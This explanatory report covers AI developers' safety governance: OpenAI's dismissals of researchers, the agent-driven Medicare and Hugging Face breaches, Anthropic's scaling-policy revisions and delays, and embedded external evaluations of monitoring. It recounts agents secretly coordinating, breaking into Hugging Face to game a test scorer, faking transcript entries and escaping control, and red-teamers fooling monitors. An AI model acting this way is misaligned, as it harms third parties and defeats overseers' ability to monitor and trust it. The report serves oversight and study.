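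On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss people for sharing safety information. They requested an answer by 13 November. The letter can embarrass OpenAI but, unlike a subpoena, can't force it to hand over the chats.

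No reply from the three oversight bodies appears to be public, and neither does a lawsuit by the researchers.

The members of Congress also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitoring system, when run on records of the breach, raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead.

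If the account of that meeting is right, the warning reached people with authority, who put the schedule first. OpenAI was later able to reduce the problem the warning described. The 30-hour figure comes from OpenAI's own test against an attack it already understood, so the system might do worse against a new one. Constantin does not identify the two employees, and they may be unconnected to the three OpenAI dismissed.

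### Telling retaliation from discipline

OpenAI dismissed the researchers about a month after METR published its report on the Hugging Face breach and the article in The Information appeared. Outsiders usually have little evidence except timing, and here the timing could fit either a company that wanted to get rid of critics or one looking for a leak. It would be stronger evidence that OpenAI wanted to get rid of critics if the company had known about the Signal chats for a year and objected only once the researchers became a nuisance.

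Better evidence would come from how the company treated other people who did the same thing. If 30 employees had used disappearing messages with outside contacts, and OpenAI had dismissed only the three who had campaigned for more outside scrutiny, the chance of picking those three at random would be about 1 in 4,000.

Even that result would not prove retaliation. The article was about monitoring, so an honest investigator would start with employees who worked on monitoring and knew outside experts on it. Safety researchers also work with outside evaluators as part of their job, so a rule against sharing information with outsiders affects them more than most engineers. OpenAI could enforce such a rule evenly and still dismiss mainly safety staff.

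A written rule from before the dispute would narrow the disagreement. Somebody at OpenAI presumably decided what Korbak was allowed to tell METR, and if that decision was in writing, a reviewer could compare it with what he sent. Wang's case may be the easiest to check, because a request to an IT department normally leaves a dated record. The Signal chats are harder to check, because unless somebody kept copies, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether the deleted messages contained secrets. An employee who wants to discuss safety with an outsider would be wise to keep the messages.

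An independent reviewer could read the confidential material without publishing it, then report whether the three broke a written rule and whether others who broke it kept their jobs. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for such a review, but it would need to choose the reviewer itself to avoid the doubts that surrounded KPMG's investigation at HBOS. It would also need to publish a full report. After WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI published only a summary of the main conclusions.

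A review might well find both that the employee committed a real breach and that the company wanted to be rid of them. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee only has to show that their report contributed to the dismissal, but this helps only if the law protects that report. The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed adult mode, raised the same difficulty nine months earlier.

### Whether colleagues fall silent

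Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, without being told why. She and the other two had already left, so they know about the mood at the company only from what former colleagues tell them. Kokotajlo, also speaking from outside the company, made a similar claim in August 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

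Direct evidence of how a dismissal affects colleagues is scarce because researchers can't dismiss employees at random. The closest evidence is Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's finding that better unemployment benefits led to more safety complaints, which suggests that a dismissal would reduce complaints if it made complaining look more dangerous. However, their study measured the cost of dismissal and did not follow people who had just seen a colleague dismissed.

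Surveys probably exaggerate how much the dismissals deter staff from reporting concerns. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They found that personal traits and circumstances were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they did. If OpenAI's staff told a survey that they were now less willing to speak up, the number of actual reports might fall by less than their answers suggested.

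Many employees also keep quiet without a dismissal to frighten them. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and most had at some point kept a concern from their boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light. A highly visible dismissal therefore adds to an existing reluctance, and it may be hard to tell by how much.

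OpenAI could check its own records for the effect. If employees raised 40 concerns in the three months before October and 15 in the three months after, the company would have reason to worry, especially if the summer had brought serious incidents. People may also answer outside evaluators less freely, which no internal statistic would show. Whoever took over Korbak's work with METR has probably heard why he thinks he lost it. If his successor now checks every answer with a lawyer, METR will learn less.

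### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. The press had reported the breach by 23 September, judging by the reports cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against OpenAI and other developers.

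The government therefore waited two to four months. How long OpenAI kept the finding to itself depends on when its staff noticed the breach. If they discovered it only in September, while searching old records, the company reported it fairly quickly and the main failure was in monitoring. This is plausible, because OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. If employees recognised the breach in June, the company left a government unaware of an intrusion into its health system for most of the summer. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date an employee first flagged the breach.

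An employee who knew before September and wanted to warn the Australian government would have had to break confidentiality. But the victim of a break-in needs to know when it happened, how the intruder got in and what data it reached, not how the model works. A developer could allow, or require, staff to pass on those facts within a few days without exposing its designs. Section 10A already sets a similar deadline for American auditors.

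OpenAI may have kept other incidents private for longer. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company refused to detail all the incidents it knew of, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. These claims come from one side of a lawsuit, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. If the attorney general is right, OpenAI has also tried to limit what an investigator with subpoena power learns.

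## Delayed and restricted models at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as the more cautious company. Since September 2023 it has had a public policy that ties decisions about its Claude models to its own test results. Outsiders can compare those decisions with the policy, although Anthropic writes the policy, can change it, and judges its own compliance.

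### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In early versions, Anthropic described dangerous abilities in advance, called capability thresholds, and set out the safeguards a model would need once it crossed one. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with ASL-2 for ordinary models and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

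Under such a rule, a tester only has to show that the model may have crossed a threshold, not that the danger justifies a delay. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an argument that a model was well short of each threshold. From then on, an unclear result counted in favour of stricter safeguards.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The policy doesn't say what happens if they disagree, so it is unclear whether the officer could stop a release that Amodei wanted.

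Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. Reports can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board on all reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, a protection that OpenAI's departing staff had to fight for in 2024.

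The reporting system covers breaches of the policy, but a model can be dangerous even if the company follows the policy. An engineer who thinks a threshold is too high, for example, has no breach to report. However, at least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

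When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it had not established this. In one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only internet access.

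Anthropic released the model with filters, called classifiers, that check requests and answers for a narrow range of dangerous material. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters. An earlier version of the filters made a model about 24% more expensive to run in Anthropic's tests and led it to refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

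Anthropic changed the conditions of the launch because of the finding, but there is no sign that it moved the date. It had already developed the filters, which made the finding much easier to act on. Without them, Anthropic would have had to either delay the launch for a long time or break its promise.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a technically skilled employee determined to steal the model's weights. It argued that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic would have failed the old standard, but a safety rule gives less assurance if the company can relax it shortly before it first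 applies.

### The 2026 revision and the promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far. The old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not keep its models' risk acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not unconditionally promise that Anthropic will meet the industry-wide standard even if other developers do not.

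| Danger | When a model crosses the threshold | What Anthropic plans to do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It gives significant help to people with a basic technical education | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| New chemical or biological weapons | It can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threat |
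| Sabotage by the model | It has enough access and independence to make a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on its behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk |
| Automated AI research | It can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development, and test models for dangerous goals |

Anthropic uses "a doubling in speed" to mean two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, their combined effect would grow ninefold. In a year at double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

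Anthropic now firmly promises to pause in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay until it has contained the risk or no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably when a pause would be hardest and most needed. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

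Anthropic's reason is that a developer that stops alone lets the least careful companies set the pace and loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. This may be true, but any developer in a race could give the same reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite points out that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of that piece replies that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise in conversation as conditional.

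A commitment to pause that executives would abandon under pressure offered less protection than it appeared to, and outsiders can learn more about the company's reasoning from the new Risk Reports. But a tester who finds that a model has crossed a threshold can no longer point to a rule that requires a pause, and may have to persuade Amodei that the danger justifies falling behind competitors. The company also has fewer firm commitments that staff could report it for breaking.

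Anthropic was worried about cases where it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. For those cases, it kept a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, both approve the Risk Report. In other cases, they receive the report only after the decision.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

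In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write programs that exploited them. Criminals with the same access could have attacked faster than software makers could release fixes.

Anthropic gave the model to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before similar models became widely available. Anthropic temporarily gave up general sales of its most capable model and promised up to $100 million in free use. It also gained much publicity and a close relationship with some of the world's largest software buyers, so the net cost is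 hard to estimate.

This is one of the clearest cases at Anthropic of a finding that changed who could use a model. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, because none of its thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic imposed it only weeks after weakening its promise to pause, which suggests that executives who take a danger seriously can act without a rule. The evidence was also unusually easy to believe, because people can test whether a security flaw is exploitable. The Opus 4 trial could only show that people had written better plans for a weapon, since nobody built one.

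### The delays announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay that disclosed several delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes one of them as a six-week delay to the public release. In the passages it quotes from the essay, however, the six-week delay is to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. The same passages describe the pause in releases as a separate decision.

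| Decision | Reason Anthropic gave | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model | Security and alignment were below a new, higher standard | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | The filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When the filters improve |
| Limit internal use of one frontier model | It needed more tests and better monitoring and controls | Not disclosed |
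| Keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research | A trial of a speed limit that Amodei wants in law | 14 days after training |

The pause in releases is the decision most clearly linked to a finding. Anthropic tested its filters, judged them inadequate and delayed some launches, though it did not say how many or what they would have earned. The pause may also be a result of better testing, since a company that gets better at breaking its own safeguards will find more reasons to hold models back. In October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for breaking its own filters against biological weapons. It had compared the system with months of attempts by outsiders paid for each weakness they found. Anthropic doesn't connect the system with the pause.

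The limit on internal use addresses a gap seen at OpenAI, where staff were already using a model widely before outside testers finished their work on it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review that takes place before the company uses a new model internally. Amodei did not say which model's use Anthropic limited, so outsiders can't tell whether that review led to the decision.

In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the pretraining delay, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Even so, someone at Anthropic must have compared its security and alignment with the new standard and found that they fell short. Every developer also had reason to raise its standards after models from Anthropic and several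 competitors broke into real computer systems during tests that summer.

The delay set Anthropic back in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to mind the delay, though the rise may have had other causes. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company has not confirmed.

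The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this figure is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the run that starts in January may begin from a better position than the one planned for November.

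This estimate measures only lost speed. Anthropic said it aimed to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. If the company used the six weeks to close a serious security hole, the delay was worth far more than three days. Outsiders can't yet judge whether it did.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if developers applied it to every new model as AI took over more of the research. Lifland expects it would then delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) estimates that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its estimate is not independent confirmation of Lifland's.

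In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the two-week wait badly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Even if all capabilities research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days. But each wait is also long enough to repeat many tests, and a dangerous result would arrive before the model had helped build its successor.

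Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. Anthropic could address this doubt by letting an outside reviewer compare the delay with its earlier training schedule.

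In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes such sacrifices, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions. All the November decisions were voluntary, so Anthropic could reverse any of them without breaking a rule. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous releases and training runs.

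### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' votes

If someone at Anthropic lost an argument with Amodei, only a higher body could overrule him. According to Fortune, Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes two centres of power above management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own shares in the company. A single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the seven founders, including Amodei, control it through a holding company.

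Ordinary shareholders therefore have almost no control. If a delay costs them money, they can sell their shares but can't vote the management out. They couldn't vote it out over a reckless decision either. The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth in the company, and they can do so without losing their votes. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

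The trust's strongest power is indirect. If the trustees thought Amodei was ignoring a serious danger, they could choose different directors, who could then replace him. But that process is slow compared with a model launch, and OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that it is hard to remove a chief executive whom the staff support. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The company must brief the trust regularly, but the briefings come from management, as did the incomplete information that OpenAI's directors received in 2022. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't name a trustee among the people who receive staff reports, so a warning might reach the trust only in the executives' own words.

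Like OpenAI's safety committee, the trust is not publicly known to have delayed, restricted or stopped any release. Anthropic could at least disclose whether the special rule has ever required the trust's approval for a Risk Report, and whether the trust has ever refused to give it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, which meant giving up his equity. He wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon had done research at the two companies for a total of three years, but only four months of that was at Anthropic.

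Several current employees publicly agreed with him. One, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Staff evidently felt able to say this under their own names, at least at the time, perhaps because Amodei had spoken about catastrophic risks for years.

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require an off switch in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it that month, but it has not become law.

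House Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to meet for only four more days before the election. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority, and they won one in November. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of people who make them. Coxon had got lawmakers' attention, but by early December they had not passed a law.

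Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Coxon may have affected the timing, but Anthropic had already said that it was putting safety ahead of speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cited the rapid progress since the summer as one of his reasons.

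Coxon's resignation is poor evidence that Anthropic ignores its testers, because his posts, as the press reported them, warned about the whole enterprise rather than a fault in a particular model. If he had reported that a filter let through 40 of 1,000 requests for help with a nerve agent, a colleague could have repeated the test, an engineer could have repaired the filter, and Anthropic could have delayed the launch until the number fell. Whistleblower bills before Congress are better suited to that kind of report. Repairing one model would not have addressed Coxon's broader concern, and if Anthropic alone had stopped, its competitors could have continued, so it made sense for him to speak to the public and lawmakers.

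In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support international tools for slowing AI down. They warned that AI might soon improve too fast for people to understand or control, but they did not accuse any company of suppressing a result.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. It reports that employees of both companies feared certain unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Amodei disclosed Anthropic's pause in releases six days later. Anthropic may have responded to its employees' fears, or may have paused before they spoke to a reporter. It has not published the dates of the test results and of the decision, which would be needed to tell which happened.

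## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

The employees who feared some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models may have had good reasons, but almost nobody outside the companies could check those reasons. Outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model remotely, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is using it internally before release. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would gain from deeper access, but the worst incidents of summer 2026 did begin inside developers, during tests.

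In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. They can watch a safeguard in operation, ask the engineer who built it how it works, and report a fault to that engineer the same day.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

The nonprofit METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own).

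A researcher acted as a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to METR (2026), the monitors did not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. METR therefore thinks current models would find the same tricks very hard.

METR found a bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Companies typically take weeks to close product reports made to their hotlines, but this bug was easier to act on because nobody could dispute that it existed and fixing it delayed no launch. METR called another flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an evaluator working remotely would probably have missed it.

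METR's public report doesn't describe any procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix a problem. METR and Anthropic had only tentatively planned a follow-up, so METR had no guarantee that it could check later whether the fixes still worked.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. Some tasks were impossible, and many agents given one looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main aim of the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick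 it.

OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice after they pointed out problems with the data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and wrote, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search. This took less than two weeks and shows that OpenAI would act on criticism of its evidence even during a crisis.

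| What the investigators received | What they did not get |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning | The ability to run the main model behind the attack |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged | Direct access to data in OpenAI's systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Records of the later break-in at OpenAI itself |

OpenAI said it had cut off access to the main model for its own researchers too. This precaution was sensible, but it kept the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

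The scope was the larger restriction. OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or its planned repairs would work. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done but could not assess OpenAI's response. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, since impossible tasks had led many agents to look for ways to cheat, but it was also the one most likely to produce an answer that suited OpenAI.

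The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. The company had about two months' warning if staff noticed the boards in May, but no internal finding to act on if they found them only afterwards, in old records.

Three people would each have had to read more than 70 transcripts a day to finish all 1,300 in six days, and most were extremely long. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and Wijk and colleagues expect that more remain. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the message board. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the original agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small.

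These problems make individual details less certain than the main account. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a basic description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI published its own report the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, but they did not see it beforehand and could not confirm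 its contents.

### Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring

While that investigation was under way, another METR employee and another Redwood employee were testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their three weeks of work, from 21 July to 11 August. They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documentation and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

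METR's evaluators found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found that, when their test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, who could fix the faults. OpenAI has since said that it patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

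A week after METR published its account, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a more extensive system that now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Within about three months of the start of the evaluators' test, OpenAI had closed the gap they identified.

It is less clear that OpenAI closed the gap because of METR. Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it was up to 21 July and did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making. The attack on Hugging Face, which ended only eight days before their test began, also gave OpenAI a strong reason of its own to monitor more.

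The attack was probably the main reason OpenAI changed its mind, since the two employees' earlier warning about monitoring reportedly had not persuaded it. The outside test may have made the change faster or more thorough. OpenAI could help clarify the test's role by publishing the date it decided to monitor all these runs. If it decided before the test began, METR's findings can't have caused the decision.

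### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

METR also reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. These are document reviews rather than embedded assessments, but METR sees more than the public does. For an earlier review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials. METR found that the risk report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

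On 20 October 2026, METR published a harsher review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

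If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet do much damage, the next model may not be safe. METR's review therefore gave Anthropic little reason to withdraw models it had already released, but a good reason to improve its evidence before building a more capable one. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced a pretraining delay. That would be a sensible response to METR's criticism, but the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism led to the delay.

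Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving them out, since describing how a monitor fails could help someone defeat it. Outside reviewers can still tell the public whether the withheld evidence is more or less favorable than the published evidence.

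### How long to stay and what to publish

The first assessments were short and covered little of what the developers do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out how later ones could go further. Most of its choices trade off learning more against keeping developers willing to take part.

A fixed-length assessment is easy to plan, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something unexpected. An open-ended one can adapt to what they find, but the evaluators and the developer may disagree about when they have seen enough. The paper recommends a permanent presence, like the government inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants. Permanent evaluators could check a month later that a repaired safeguard still works. They might also become friendly with the people they assess, so the paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

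Developers who decide whether to invite evaluators may invite them mainly when they expect a good result. Regularly scheduled visits avoid this but give staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which food inspectors make, show normal conditions better, but they are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

To stay independent, evaluators should declare conflicts of interest, avoid significant business ties with the developer and never accept payment that depends on the result. They could also wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. These rules can make it harder to find evaluators, because few people have the necessary skills. The paper therefore opposes a blanket ban on anyone who has had ties to a developer.

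An outside assessment can lead to no publication, a bare statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. A bare statement may be worse than publishing nothing if people take it to mean that the developer passed. Some agreements could include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings. This may persuade a reluctant company to take part, but readers would then learn least about the worst results.

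The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could remove sensitive information but not criticism, and evaluators would say whether the missing parts affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish a response saying which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others. This would make it much easier to find out whether findings lead to action, because outsiders could compare each recommendation with what the developer did about it.

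### Who has to answer a finding

The paper describes four ways of handling a serious finding, each of which takes it further from the team that caused the problem.

| Where the finding can go | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed route beyond the developer's staff | Easy for the developer to accept | Senior people may never hear of it |
| A named senior employee responsible for safety | One person has to answer | That person may lack authority or want to play it down |
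| The board or another oversight body | Can overrule management | May lack independence or act too slowly |
| A government body | May have legal power over the company | Developers may refuse to take part |

Making a named employee responsible for findings is useful because, if 12 engineers receive a report, each can assume that another is dealing with it. A finding may also stay with the team whose work it criticises. The paper recommends that the named person review every finding and oversee the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board. It also proposes adding a government body later, for cases where the board fails too.

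One of its examples of a suitable employee is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. But that officer and the chief executive make the final decision on Anthropic's risk assessments, so an evaluator who found an assessment too optimistic would be complaining to one of the two people who had approved it. The design therefore needs to include the board.

Evaluators also have conflicts of interest, even when nobody pays them. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation and doesn't appear to need one, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The free credits were probably harmless too, because the investigators spent them on the work itself. But METR needs developers to give it access. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this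 affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions.

This unusually frank admission describes much the same pressure that Gujarat's pollution auditors felt, though evaluators risk losing access rather than fees. Assigning evaluators at random, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat, would relieve that pressure. But developers would then have to open their most secret systems to people they had not chosen, which few would do voluntarily.

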